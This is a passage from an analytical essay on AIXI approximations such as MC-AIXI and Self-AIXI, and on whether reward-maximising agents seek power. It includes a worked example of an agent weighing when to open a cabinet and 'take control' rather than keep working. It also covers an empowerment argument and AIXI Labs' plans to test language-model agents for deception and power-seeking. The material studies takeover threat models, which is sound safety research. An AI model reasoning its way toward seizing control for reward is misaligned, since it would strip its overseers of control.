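Some approximations copy AIXI's structure directly, and Turner's argument gives no reason to expect restraint from them. The best known is the program in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which learned to play Pac-Man and other simple games.

The number of futures in AIXI's full search grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle has 64 combinations, so ten cycles have about 10^18 possible futures. The program samples some of these futures at random. It builds a tree of actions and percepts, records the average reward along each branch, and takes most of its samples from the branches that look best. Given enough time, the averages approach the true values under the program's model.

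The program replaces AIXI's set of all programs with a mixture of small decision trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and simpler trees get more weight. A theorem limits the mixture's total error, but the limit is useful only if one of the trees describes the world well, and none of them could describe a laboratory with people in it. The program pursued reward as openly as AIXI does, but it was harmless because its model of the world was too limited and it could act only within its games.

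### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a closer theoretical relative of trained systems. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns habits and improves them. It keeps AIXI's mixture of possible worlds, ξ, and adds a mixture of possible policies, ζ (zeta), which it uses to predict its own actions. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

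Here h is the history, and Q is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI assumes that all its later actions will be optimal, and it has to find them by search. Self-AIXI optimises only the next action. That action then becomes part of its history, so ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the agent assumes that behaviour when it evaluates its next choice. Game-playing programs such as MuZero learn similarly, by training a network to predict the moves that a search recommends.

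An example shows how habits could delay a takeover. As in earlier sections, work is worth 80 and lasting control is worth 100, with a discount factor of 0.99. To gain control, the agent must first open a cabinet, which takes one step and gives no reward. AIXI values opening the cabinet at 99 and opens it at once. Self-AIXI predicts whether it would then take control or close the cabinet and return to work. If it gives probability q to taking control, opening the cabinet is worth 0.99 × (80 + 20q), which is more than 80 only when q is above about 4 per cent. If q is 1 per cent, it keeps working, even though it would take control if the cabinet were already open.

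This is a precise version of the local minimum from the 2013 debate. Catt and colleagues nevertheless prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's in the long run under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", limits how much further the agent's predicted habits may fall short of the best plan after an unusual action than after its normal ones. In the example, they fall short by 19.8 after the agent opens the cabinet and by 19 after another step of work. The ratio is about 1.04, but the theorem requires it to stay below about 1.01, so the theorem doesn't cover the example.

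The second assumption therefore rules out the kind of trap in the example. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies it except in some exotic cases. They also leave open which sets of policies satisfy the first assumption.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" compares an approximation of Self-AIXI with an approximation of AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two. The paper suggests that large language models could supply the predictions such an agent needs. It also suggests that the agent's separate model of its own behaviour is a safety advantage because people could inspect it, though this advantage is lost if a black-box predictor supplies the model.

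Self-AIXI shows that an agent with learned habits can converge to AIXI. This doesn't answer Turner's objection, because Self-AIXI is defined to maximise reward at every step, and he doubts that training produces agents that do this.

### Does Self-AIXI seek power for its own sake?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that the argument does hold for agents that only approximate AIXI. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about through its actions. An agent that can choose among four doors to different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions all have the same result has none. If AIXI-like agents sought empowerment directly, they might take control of things even when this brought no extra reward.

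The argument has several gaps. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule that measures the difference between the agent's habits and the optimal policy, with a weight λ. They acknowledge that λ is zero in the 2023 definition. In their main text λ is positive, which lowers the score of actions that the optimal policy favours more than the agent's habits do, but in an appendix they call λ negative. The new rule also requires the agent to know the optimal policy, which it is supposed to be learning.

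In Hayashi and Takahashi's central equation, "variational empowerment" equals true empowerment minus the gap between habits and optimal policy. They argue that the gap closes as Self-AIXI learns, and that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum. But closing the gap only makes the two quantities equal. An agent in the locked cell could close the gap completely and still have no empowerment, and the equation gives it no reason to leave. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments. There is still the older argument that AIXI and Self-AIXI should be expected to seek power because power often brings more reward.

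### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, a London non-profit announced in July 2026, intends to study how far real systems converge on AIXI. Its core team consists of founder and director Wyeth, research director Hutter, and research scientist Aram Ebtekar. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

The founders are among those who expect long-horizon learners to converge on AIXI as they become more powerful, but they don't know what path the convergence takes or how close it gets. They also list more specific questions they can't yet answer:

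- How should a theory describe agents that are part of their world and reason about themselves as they improve?
- How do limits on computation and model size change the preference for simple hypotheses?
- How should an ideal predictor rescale the universal prior so that its probabilities add up to one?
- Is there a better predictor than Solomonoff's that some procedure could still approximate?

Wyeth provisionally treats AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no trained system ever converges to AIXI.

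In a comment on the announcement, the critic who objected that AIXI ignores what reward is meant to signal found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approach AIXI. Self-AIXI supports this claim. But the critic saw little reason to believe that the systems companies train will approach AIXI as they improve.

Experiments might help decide the second claim. AIXI Labs plans to test language-model agents for the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour that its theory predicts, and says it will publish results that go against its expectations. Another commenter proposed a modern version of the Pac-Man agent, in which a language model would suggest possible actions and write the programs that calculate reward. The team already called roughly this idea MC-AIXI-LLM. Such an agent would be designed to search for reward, so it could show how a weak AIXI-like planner behaves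 when it knows something about people. It would take a separate test to find out whether ordinary training produces such a planner.
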